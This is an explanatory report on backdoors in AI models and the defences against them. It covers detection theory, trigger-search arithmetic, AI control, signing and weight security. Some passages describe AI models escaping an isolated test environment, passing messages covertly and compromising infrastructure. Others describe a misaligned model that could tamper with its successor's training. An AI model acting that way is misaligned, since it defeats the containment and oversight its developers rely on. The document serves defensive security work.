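The white-box guarantees assume that the auditor has no clean copy of the same model. A firm with a trusted copy can compare hashes and see that someone has changed the file, however well the attacker hid the backdoor. In their proof, Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with a version of the original that has harmless random noise added, not with the original itself. Someone who has the original weights can easily see that they have changed, but can't efficiently tell whether the change is only noise or also contains a backdoor. The firm doesn't need to know which it is, because it can reject any file that differs from the one it approved.

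This only works if a clean copy exists. In the random-features construction, the backdoor goes in at the first step of training, so Snoogle never has a clean version, and the hash it publishes is that of the backdoored model. The firm has the same problem with its contractor's adapter if the backdoor went in during training.

### When detection is possible

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against every attacker without assuming something about the attack, except when there are very few possible inputs. They stress that detection can still succeed in specific settings. A firm buying a detector should therefore ask what assumptions about the attack it relies on.

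A defender may also do better by judging one input at a time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game. The attacker chooses a function and is then given a random trigger. The attacker then makes a backdoored version that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which.

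For a defender with unlimited computing power, the lowest achievable error rate is roughly proportional to ε × *d*, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of model is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that such models can label in every possible combination. If the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in *d*, the defender is almost always right. The defender repeatedly trains new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers, then takes their majority vote on the input in question. The samples rarely include a backdoored input, so the new models usually give the clean answer. If most of them disagree with the suspect model, the input is probably a trigger.

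In a simple type of model, a backdoor triggered by fewer inputs is easier to catch, because the model has to behave strangely to make an exception for so few. A decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes/no questions, needs an unusually long series to make the exception. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender can check the length of the series, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

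The general strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any type of model that a program can learn efficiently from examples. They also show that no fast defence exists for general circuits of reasonable size if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so under those assumptions no fast defence works for all neural networks. Ordinary training may never produce networks like that. The positive results may not hold against an attacker who can choose the trigger freely.

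Attackers who can only poison data are weaker than Snoogle. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) shows that, for some simple types of model, a developer with enough data can either learn a classifier that resists the backdoor or recognise that the training set is corrupt. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who influences training only through the labels on poisoned examples, which mark the inputs that count as triggers. If those examples are enough to teach the model the attacker's rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

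Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When the secret was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. So an attacker who only poisons labels can't install a working trigger rule and keep it secret from a defender who has the weights and enough labelled examples.

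However, the result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. The defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, which having the weights does not provide. The result also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly, control the random numbers or design the poisoned texts around a secret key. The firm's contractor could do any of these, while someone who plants text on public web pages could only design the texts around a key.

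### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences treat a model without first checking it for a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues propose smoothing, which means running the model on many slightly noisy versions of an input and averaging the answers. Suppose the outputs range from −1 to 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ. A trigger that changes the input by a distance of σ/10 can then move the averaged output by at most about 0.38, no matter who trained the model. This gives the customer a robustness guarantee for the smoothed model that nobody could give for the original. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows σ can design a trigger that makes larger changes to the input.

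*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) identifies another problem with smoothing. Suppose a tax authority uses a model to decide whom to audit, and the model's supplier has a secret list of people to favour. The supplier can corrupt the model's answers for every input close to a favoured person's tax return, so the average of those answers will also be corrupt.

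Their alternative is to query the model on random inputs from across the whole range and work out the answer from its outputs. Take a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. Each attempt makes three calls, so it fails at most 45 percent of the time, and the majority answer over many attempts is almost certainly right.

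The same idea works on a model if the correct answers are close to a linear function. The defender picks two random points on a line through the input of interest, extrapolates from the model's answers there, then repeats this and takes the median. An attacker who has corrupted only a few inputs can't control those random points. However, errors grow in proportion to the number of input variables. The 2024 paper has similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

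These proofs require only good average accuracy from the model, which the customer can check, but they assume a lot about the task. A credit score might be roughly linear in income and debt, but nobody knows of a formula that would let the firm work out the right shell command for one request from the answers to other, random requests. Practical methods for removing backdoors from language models therefore lack this kind of guarantee.

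### How many tests it takes to meet a trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues describe the risk of undetectable backdoors as "real and likely widespread", but their proofs show only that the risk is real, not how common such backdoors are. Nobody can count backdoors that leave no trace, so a lack of known cases isn't strong evidence either way. Still, an attacker has little reason to build cryptography into a model if a simpler backdoor would pass the checks that customers run. Simpler backdoors are hard to find mostly because there are so many possible triggers to test.

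Suppose the trigger appears in a fraction *p* of the inputs the firm tests. The chance that *N* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls to 5 percent when *N* is about 3/*p*. If the trigger is a software library that comes up in one task in 1,000, the firm needs about 3,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of encountering it. If the library comes up in one task in a million, the firm needs about three million tests. A person or an automated check also has to recognise the bad behaviour when it happens.

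The calculation is only useful if the tests resemble real use. The backdoor in Pallakonda and colleagues' agents activated only when the system date reached 2026, so a firm could have run any number of tests in 2025 without seeing it. A tester who set the clock forward would almost certainly have found it on the first request.

If the trigger is a random string, the tester has to guess. A string of 12 lower-case letters has 26¹², or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶, possibilities. Trying them all at a million a second would take roughly 3,000 years, and the firm's server could not run a language model anywhere near that fast.

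The search is much easier if near matches also work, as Microsoft found they often do. The following table assumes a million random guesses per second.

| Wrong letters the trigger tolerates | Strings that work | Average time to find one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 years |
| Up to 1 | 301 | 10 years |
| Up to 2 | 41,551 | 27 days |
| Up to 3 | 3,479,051 | 8 hours |

If each correct letter of a 12-letter trigger makes the hidden behaviour measurably more likely, a tester can find the letters one at a time, in at most 12 × 26 = 312 tests. This method doesn't work on the signature backdoor, because a signature with one wrong bit fails as completely as a random string.

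## Deciding whether to put the perimeter first

Ordinary security tools miss learned backdoors, and nobody can guarantee finding one in a finished language model, so a natural response is to focus on keeping attackers away from the model. The perimeter is the controlled boundary around a model's weights, its training data, the training pipeline and the machines that serve it. Putting the perimeter first means spending additional money on that boundary rather than on inspecting the model or monitoring its behavior. Whether this is wise depends mostly on how attackers are likely to get in and how well the boundary keeps them out.

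### The case for prevention

If a defender can't detect tampering later, the best chance to deal with it is before it happens. Miyazono's brief for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes tampering at any stage of an AI system's creation as "difficult to impossible to detect", and claims that there are no known strategies for detecting, preventing or mitigating such attacks. That claim is out of date, since Pallakonda and colleagues detected their own backdoor in three ways. It would also be an odd argument for prevention, because if it were true, there would be no known way to prevent the attacks either. But the case for prevention needs only the weaker claim that a defender can't count on finding a backdoor once it is in the weights.

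The damage from a backdoor also gets harder to repair the longer it goes unnoticed. In Banerjee and Aarne's imagined attack on American software, the AI company discovers the backdoor in its coding agent only after nine months. By then nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, so companies and government agencies end up rewriting years of infrastructure. The software firm could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If its agent makes 20 changes a working day, it will make nearly 4,000 in nine months. Someone would have to recheck them all, along with any later code that builds on them.

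Access controls are also much easier to check than learned behaviour. The firm can list every account on its server that is allowed to change the adapter, then try to change it from all the others. With 40 accounts and three protected folders, there are 120 permissions, and a script could test them all in minutes, whereas no script could try every possible trigger. Testing the permissions doesn't prove that nobody can get in, because an intruder might exploit a software flaw that bypasses them. But it does show whether the permissions work as intended, and the firm can repeat the test every night.

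These writers all recommend more than perimeter security. Miyazono proposes a $250 million pilot that would hire two contractors for each of seven tasks, at $10 million per contractor, and spend another $45 million on secure computing clusters and prototype data centres. Some contractors would try to poison training data or break into AI labs, while others would try to catch the poisoning or advise the labs on network, physical and personnel security. The Belfer Center argued in 2019 that programmers can't fix weaknesses in learned models as they would bugs, so organisations need plans for responding to attacks as well as measures that make attacks harder.

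### Attackers who are already inside

The main objection to putting the perimeter first is that many attackers never have to cross it. For example, the developer's own software brings in poisoned web pages, so a better firewall would not keep them out. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

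Suppliers can also be inside the perimeter. An authorised employee of the software firm installed the contractor's adapter on the server, and every access control worked as intended.

The developer's own staff are another threat. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of backdoors made by editing weights directly, points to insiders who can write to the weights before deployment. Banerjee and Aarne judge an insider attack moderately likely and consider nation-states the most likely attackers. The two threats overlap because a foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls or pass off unusual access as a business need.

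An AI model can also be an insider. AI companies already use their models to write code, and many also want to use them for AI research. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a model with goals its developer didn't intend could then tamper with the training of its successor. They thought models at the time probably couldn't do this, but expected that to change soon.

### Zero trust

Network security specialists had a similar argument two decades ago. Companies used to put a firewall between the internet and the office network and trust most of what was behind it. The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs founded in 2004, argued that this no longer made sense because staff were working from laptops, suppliers needed access to internal systems, and a lot of traffic passed through the firewall anyway. The group wanted companies to protect individual systems and data instead, which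 it called "de-perimeterisation".

*Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST Special Publication 800-207, 2020) sets out a later version of the idea. Under zero trust, a computer gets no special treatment for being on the company network. When someone requests access to a resource, a policy engine checks who the user is, what state the device is in and other evidence, then allows or refuses that one session. On a traditional network, a thief with an administrator's password for the software firm's server might be able to reach everything behind the firewall, but under zero trust the policy engine could refuse the login if it came from an unfamiliar laptop.

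Banerjee and Aarne apply the same principle to models under the name AI control. The defender keeps checking what a model does after deployment, even if it passed a test beforehand. This extends zero trust for networks, which would do little about a backdoored agent because the agent's identity and machine are both approved.

### How well boundaries hold against capable AI

Jericho and zero trust responded to human attackers, but AI models can now break into some networks on their own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability with simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

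By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. If the runs were independent, this result implies a success rate of at least 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

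The conditions favoured the models. Their cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave them a head start. A competent team might well notice an intruder within five hours and cut the connection. The missing safeguards are a weaker reason to discount the result, because attackers can run open-weight models without them.

The result also weakens the argument that access controls are easy to check. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the models found ways into the network even though it had been through threat modelling (a systematic study of how someone might attack it) and a security review of its design. A firm can verify all its permissions and still overlook a route that doesn't depend on them.

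Some targets still hold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware, with challenges in four grades of difficulty.

| Challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the grades don't reliably predict how difficult a challenge is for an AI model. The zero success rate on Elite challenges is encouraging evidence that well-built boundaries can hold, but the success rate on Hard challenges more than doubled from one model to the next.

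In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past this isolation and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had planted a backdoor or instructed the models to do this. In its technical report, OpenAI calls their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test tasks, and attributes much of the activity to an unreleased research model. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved.

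The failure of the isolation is a reason to build better isolation, but OpenAI also had time to notice that something was wrong. Agents had started passing messages through an internal package repository in May, and in early July they compromised the repository and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. According to the technical report, guardrails OpenAI already uses in its public products would have classified the activity as unsafe. OpenAI concluded that prevention, detection and mitigation must each be robust and independent of the others.

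Most break-ins by AI have needed less skill. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Most of them used basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Criminals seem to be doing much the same. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses involved are new. Routine work on the perimeter should therefore still prevent a good share of attacks, even if it wouldn't have protected the Zero Energy network.

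### A small boundary around the weights

Those who favour putting the perimeter first can reply that much of this evidence is about the wrong boundary. A perimeter around a whole company has to let through email, web browsing, visiting laptops and dozens of suppliers, whereas the place where the company keeps its model weights needs very few connections. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC itself gave advice along these lines, which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises as exposing less to the internet and installing security patches within hours.

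A boundary around write access can be smaller still. Every machine that serves a model needs read access to its weights, which is enough to steal them. Planting a backdoor in finished weights requires write access, which hardly anyone needs. Of the 40 accounts on the software firm's server, perhaps two ever have to install an adapter, so the firm could remove write access from the other 38 without slowing anyone down. It could also require both employees who keep write access to approve each change, so that neither could swap the adapter alone and an attacker would need to take over both accounts.

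This is closer to zero trust than it may sound. NIST compares a conventional network to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint can move freely around the departure area. It advises making that area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint close to whatever it protects. Zero trust therefore replaces the perimeter around the company with one around each valuable resource. A security team could follow NIST's advice and still put the perimeter first, provided it meant the perimeter around the weights.

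Small boundaries are harder to maintain during training because the pipeline keeps rewriting the weights, and Banerjee and Aarne note that this leaves no stable hash to compare them with. Shared services can also weaken a small boundary. The July models were inside one, but OpenAI says they got out by exploiting flaws in shared infrastructure. A boundary around the weights protects them only from unauthorised changes, so it does nothing about poisoned web pages or a dishonest contractor.

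### The four layers of "AI Integrity"

Banerjee and Aarne respond to these gaps with four layers of defence, of which the perimeter is only the first.

| Layer | What the defender does | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security | Controls who can change weights, training data and data filters | Insiders with access; poisoned public data |
| Data auditing | Filters training data and records where it came from | Poison that looks harmless |
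| Model auditing | Tests the model's behaviour and examines its weights | Backdoors built to evade the tests |
| AI control | Monitors, restricts and isolates the model in use | Harmful actions that look like normal work |

The scheme makes sense because the layers miss different things. If a poisoned document gets past the data filter, an auditor may still find its effects in the weights, and if the auditor misses them, a monitor may block the resulting command. A footnote also suggests buying AI systems from several developers and using them to check one another's work.

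But Banerjee and Aarne themselves consider all four layers underdeveloped. Many of the infrastructure controls also slow down the people who work with them. For example, a company can split its data-filtering work among separate teams so that no single insider understands the whole system, but the filters may then get worse because the teams can't share what they know. The few people who still understand the whole system also become more powerful, which is a problem if the company was worried about insiders in the first place.

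### A worked budget

A company that can't afford all four layers at once has to decide which to pay for first. Suppose a large AI developer faces a 5 percent chance each year of a compromise that would cost it $1 billion. Its expected loss is $50 million a year. These figures and those for the two defences below are invented.

The first defence is a tighter boundary that prevents half of all compromises. The second is a detector that catches 30 percent of compromised models before they do any harm. If the two work independently,

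expected loss = *p* × *L* × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *d*)

where *p* is the yearly chance of a compromise, *L* is its cost, *b* is the share of compromises that the boundary prevents, and *d* is the share of the rest that the detector catches. The boundary alone lowers the expected loss to $25 million and the detector alone to $35 million. Together they lower it to $17.5 million.

On these numbers the boundary should come first, because it saves $25 million a year and the detector saves $15 million. Once the boundary is in place, the detector saves only another $7.5 million, because there are fewer compromises left to catch.

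Changing *p* or *L* doesn't affect which defence saves more. If cheap AI attacks doubled the yearly chance of a compromise to 10 percent, every figure would double. That would justify spending more on both defences, but the boundary would still save more. The ranking depends on *b*, *d* and what each defence costs. The following table shows the expected yearly loss in millions of dollars when one assumption changes.

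| Assumption | Boundary alone | Detector alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 25 | 35 | 17.5 |
| The detector catches 91.4% | 25 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 60% of the risk bypasses the boundary | 40 | 35 | 28 |
| The detector works only after half the damage is done | 25 | 42.5 | 21.3 |
| The boundary costs $20 million a year and the detector $2 million (costs included) | 45 | 37 | 39.5 |

The 91.4 percent comes from Zeng and colleagues, whose detector caught that share of altered checkpoints without needing a clean copy for comparison. The detector would easily beat the boundary if it did as well on every kind of compromise, but they studied only one kind of weight editing. If it caught nothing else, such edits would have to make up about 55 percent of the total risk before the detector saved more than the boundary. If they made up 20 percent, it would catch only 18 percent of all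 compromises. It also wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of clean checkpoints, so a developer that scanned 50 clean ones a year would have about five false alarms to investigate.

The share of the risk that bypasses the boundary is probably the most important unknown. A boundary that stops half of all intrusions does nothing about poisoned web text or a supplier's backdoor. If those routes make up more than 40 percent of the risk, the boundary saves less than the 30 percent detector. A boundary that AI attackers can usually get through has the same effect. If it covered every route but stopped only one attack in five, the expected loss would be $40 million, as in the table. The Zero Energy result makes a stopping rate that low plausible for a network that nobody is watching, though not for every boundary.

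Costs can reverse the ranking even when the boundary is more effective. In the last row of the table, the developer does best by buying only the detector. Adding the boundary would reduce the expected loss by another $17.5 million but would cost $20 million.

The formula assumes that the two defences work independently, which probably overstates the benefit of combining them. Attackers who can get through a tight boundary tend to be skilled, and skilled attackers are better at hiding a backdoor. If the detector caught only 10 percent of the compromises that got past the boundary, the two defences together would leave an expected loss of $22.5 million instead of $17.5 million. An intruder who took over the machine that runs the detector could defeat both defences at once, which is a good reason to run the detector somewhere else.

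The software firm's position differs from the developer's. Suppose it faces a 5 percent yearly chance of a $2 million loss, for an expected loss of $100,000 a year. It didn't train the base model or the adapter, and its agent reads documents from strangers all day. If 80 percent of its risk comes through the model, the adapter and those documents, perimeter security that halves the remaining risk saves only $10,000 a year, while a detector or monitor that caught 30 percent of all compromises would save $30,000. An expensive network security system would therefore be a poor purchase. But removing write access from 38 accounts takes only an afternoon, so the firm should still do that first.

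## Protecting the weights and the training pipeline

The software firm should first list what it is protecting, then remove write access from 38 of its 40 accounts. After that, it should require two people for every change and release, sign each checkpoint, verify the signature whenever a machine loads the model, and keep logs that nobody can alter.

### Listing the assets and cutting access

The firm's agent depends on the base model, the adapter, the chat template, the standing instructions and the program that runs its commands. The contractor, who trains the adapter, also has to list the fine-tuning data, the training code and its libraries, the source of random numbers and the signing key. A large developer should list its data filters too, because Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could replace a good filter with a less accurate one.

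For each item, the list should show who can read it and who can change it, since someone who can only read the weights can steal them but can't tamper with them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers only theft and excludes open-weight models, since anyone can already copy them. The firm's base model is open-weight, so tampering is a much greater concern for it than theft.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to a frontier model's weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. To protect against insiders and criminal groups, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, at most 50 access the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies.

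Programs' access needs limits too. If the firm's serving program can only read the weights, an intruder who takes over that program can't use it to save a changed model.

### Requiring two people

Two-person approval works best when few people have access. Suppose each person has a 2 percent chance of being disloyal or having a hijacked account, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that a group contains enough such people to approve a malicious change.

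| People with access | One approval required | Two required | Three required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 60% | 32% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.4% | 0.008% |

Cutting the group from 100 people to 5 helps more than adding a second approver to the large group, and doing both helps far more than either alone. The real chances could be higher, because one phishing campaign can hijack several accounts on the same team, or lower, because two disloyal employees may not know about each other.

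In a reply to Ladish and Heim's *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, a commenter proposed requiring more approvers than the number of moles expected in the worst case. The commenter conceded that such a system would require a great deal of money, time and bureaucracy. A firm could give write access to three employees and require approval from any two of them, so that an urgent fix can still go ahead when one is on holiday.

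The rule is useless if there is a way around it. RAND's examples are a "force submit" option and direct access to the underlying files. The firm can test for this by asking one approver to try to replace the adapter without anyone else's approval.

Model releases should follow the same approval rule as changes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve each new model before it goes into use, and that someone independently check that the running model matches the approved checkpoint.

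### Signing a model

A model usually consists of several files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers them all with one signature. The signing program computes a hash of each file, including the weights, the settings and any datasets the publisher wants to cover, then signs the list of hashes. To verify the model, the firm's software checks the signature on the list, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the listed ones. The check fails if any listed file has changed, including one that holds the chat template.

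The contractor could sign with a secret key, but would then have to guard it for years. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore, a set of tools that ties each signature to the signer's login identity instead. The firm has to set its software to accept only the contractor's signature, because an attacker can sign a backdoored model under another name.

Sigstore records each signature in a public, append-only log. The documentation for the signing software, *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, advises signers to watch this log for signatures they didn't make. If someone hijacked the contractor's login and signed a backdoored adapter, the signature would be valid, but the contractor could spot the extra entry and warn customers.

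### One adapter from training to serving

Google advises signing a model during training and verifying it before every use. The table follows the contractor's adapter through this process.

| Step | Check | Substitution the check exposes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor loads the base model for fine-tuning | Verify the publisher's signature | A base model that someone swapped after publication | A backdoor in the publisher's own model |
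| Training ends and the program saves the adapter | Sign it immediately | None yet, but later checks depend on this signature | Poisoned data or tampered training code |
| The contractor tests and releases the adapter | Verify before testing and again before release | A swap in the contractor's storage | A backdoor that the tests miss |
| The firm downloads the adapter | Verify the contractor's signature | A swap on the hosting platform or during the download | An older adapter that the contractor also signed |
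| Two employees install the adapter | Compare its hash with that of the version the firm tested | An older or different version | A change after installation |
| The server loads the adapter | Verify the signature and hash again | A swap on the firm's own disk | A change in memory after loading |

The firm needs its own record of the approved hash because old signatures stay valid. After the contractor fixes a security problem in the adapter, an intruder could reinstall the flawed version, and its signature would still pass the check. The firm also needs a new signature if it converts the adapter to another format, because conversion changes the hash.

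The firm should log each of these steps, including who approved the adapter, what tests they ran and how they expected it to behave. The people whose actions appear in the log must not be able to edit it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest drives that allow data to be written only once. A cheaper method is to link the entries:

hash of entry = hash(text of entry + hash of previous entry)

Anyone who alters or deletes an old entry breaks every link after it. An intruder could still recompute the whole chain, so the firm should regularly copy the latest hash to a machine that the approvers can't access.

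A valid signature proves only that the adapter hasn't changed since it was signed, so an adapter trained on poisoned data would still pass every check in the table. For the same reason, Google makes its guarantee conditional on trustworthy training infrastructure.

In an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that signing stored files doesn't cover where the training data came from or what the model outputs. The proposal would extend signatures along the whole chain, from training data to each answer. That would make a poisoned document easier to trace, but the document could still have a valid signature.

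### Checking weights in GPU memory

Verifying a model at every load can be slow. Conventional tools compute the hash on the computer's main processor (CPU), while the model runs on graphics processors (GPUs). *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing on the CPU takes up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 50 minutes. Some systems also load weights straight from storage into GPU memory, so the CPU never handles them.

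Gan and Ghodsi's tool, Sentry, checks the weights once they are in GPU memory. It divides them into 8,192-byte blocks and hashes many blocks at once. It then builds a Merkle tree by combining the hashes in pairs and hashing each pair until only one hash is left, and uses that hash to verify the signature. An attacker can't swap the file between the check and loading, because Sentry checks the copy that the model will use.

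Sentry's fastest version computed these hashes 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The largest gain, for GPT2-XL, would cut 26 seconds to about a tenth of a second. The comparison somewhat favours Sentry because the CPU processed the file sequentially. Gains were smaller for SHA-256, a common type of hash for which modern CPUs have special instructions.

| Overhead | Sentry's result |
|---|---|
| Extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL | 54 MB, or 0.6% of the model's size |
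| Time to sign a model with a single hash | 9 milliseconds |
| Extra storage for an image model with a hash for each layer | 0.11% |
| Extra storage for datasets | 5% to 6.5% |
| Share of data-processing time spent on checking images | 13%, compared with 41% on the CPU |
| Share of data-processing time spent on checking text | 5%, compared with 76% on the CPU |

Training data needs a different kind of hash because training programs shuffle it and often mix several sources. Sentry hashes each item and adds the hashes into a running total for each source, which comes out the same in any order. But in the procedure Gan and Ghodsi describe, Sentry can verify the total only after the whole dataset has gone through. By then the model has already trained on any item that someone replaced, and the developer would have to return to an earlier checkpoint.

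GPT2-XL was the largest model in the test, so Sentry's speed on much larger models is uncertain. Sentry also works only on NVIDIA GPUs and depends on the machines that do the signing and checking being secure. An intruder with full control of the firm's server could turn it off.

Gan and Ghodsi argue for checking models before every use partly because insiders can tamper with stored files, and they cite an intern who sabotaged AI models at ByteDance. Sentry would most benefit a company that constantly loads models onto many machines. The software firm could manage without it because it rarely needs to restart its server, and a CPU could hash a model with seven billion weights (about 14 gigabytes) in roughly 42 seconds even at the slow rate above.

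### Why training is harder to check

The weights change at every step of training, so there is no stable hash to check them against. If an intruder altered them partway through, the resulting checkpoint would look much like any other.

One response, suggested by Banerjee and Aarne, is to record the weights at every training step, possibly along with the data, random seeds and other numbers used in each update, though they expect storage to be a major bottleneck. If a one-terabyte model trains for 100,000 steps and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, copies of the weights alone would take up 100,000 terabytes and cost $2 million a month. Keeping one copy per 1,000 steps would reduce this to 100 terabytes and $2,000 a month.

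Stored copies of the weights show how they changed, but not whether the changes were legitimate. An auditor can check by starting from one copy, repeating the recorded training steps and comparing the result with the next copy. Repeating the entire run would roughly double the computing bill. If the copies divide the run into 100 segments, repeating five at random would add only about 5 percent. This spot check would have a 5 percent chance of catching an attacker who tampered with one segment, and about a 68 percent chance of catching one who tampered with 20.

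This method requires training to give exactly the same result each time, but it normally doesn't. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly affect the total. In a large cluster, that order can vary from run to run, and even a tiny difference in the weights produces a different hash. The auditor could instead accept nearly identical weights, but an attacker might then hide small changes within the permitted difference. Banerjee and Aarne therefore call for more research on reproducible training. If the original training data was poisoned, however, even an exact rerun would use the same data and produce the same backdoor.

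Another approach is to control which programs can change the weights. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose that the chips used for training should run only signed code. Engineers would have to test and sign all code in advance and could not type commands directly into the machines that hold the weights. This would make it hard for an intruder to run a program that edits the weights during training. But current chips don't fully support this. For example, code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area of the CPU, whereas the draft standard calls for the AI chip to enforce it independently.

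### Security levels for theft and tampering

Thiergart and colleagues take the term SL5 from RAND, which defines five security levels by the attackers a system should withstand. SL1 protects against amateurs, and SL2 against most professional hackers who make a moderate effort. SL3 adds criminal groups and insiders, SL4 adds most operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 adds the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

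Some of RAND's measures against theft also protect against tampering. The table compares them with signatures, which don't prevent someone from copying a file.

| Measure | Against theft | Against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Few people with access | Yes | Yes, if it limits write access |
| Two-person approval | Yes, for copying | Yes, for changes |
| Logs that nobody can edit | Help detect it | Help detect it |
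| Comparing software with a trusted copy | Yes, if someone disabled a safeguard | Yes |
| Limits on data leaving the system | Yes | No |
| Signatures on models | No | Yes |

The trusted copy, which RAND calls a "gold image", is a read-only version of the software that protects the weights. The security team regularly compares the running software with it. RAND notes that organisations could extend this method to protect the integrity of the whole system.

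Limits on outgoing data are very effective against theft but don't help with tampering. One of RAND's designs lets only 400 kilobytes an hour leave the server, so stealing a one-terabyte model through that channel would take about 285 years. But the same design lets authorised users upload any code and data, so a disloyal researcher might be able to plant a backdoor in an afternoon unless other controls prevented changes to the weights.

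The draft SL5 standard covers tampering as well as theft. It assumes attackers comparable to 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. It puts the most valuable weights in isolated areas called Weight Enclaves, inside a network with no outside connections. RAND's own follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), covers theft and applies a similar set of levels to research know-how, which staff can give away in a short conversation.

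### What developers and governments say

The draft standard is better evidence of what developers are planning than of what they do now. It thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, among others, but says that this doesn't imply their endorsement. Its goal is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-leader of the group behind the standard said that AI companies' weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though this would probably become less common. A company that still kept weights on laptops would fail SL2, the second of RAND's five levels, which requires companies to keep weights only on servers. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, models escaped a test environment and compromised research infrastructure, which is more recent evidence that a leading developer's internal boundaries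 can fail.

Signing has made more visible progress. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of their signing software in 2025. Google said it planned to build signing into the upload process of model-sharing platforms, so publishers would not have to set it up themselves.

Thiergart and colleagues build on NIST's SP 800-53, a general government catalogue of security controls whose current revision dates from 2020. It includes two-person approval and recommends rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also includes lists of permitted programs and signature checks before installation. But NIST wrote the signature control for software and firmware, so a developer could follow it and still load unsigned weights. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary guidance specifically for AI systems.

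Companies may also need government help to vet staff. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against the most capable states, which is one reason they require two-person approval for operations on the weights. They leave open whether companies will need access to government clearance programmes. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further and proposes a national effort to reach that level.

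## Keeping poisoned data out of training

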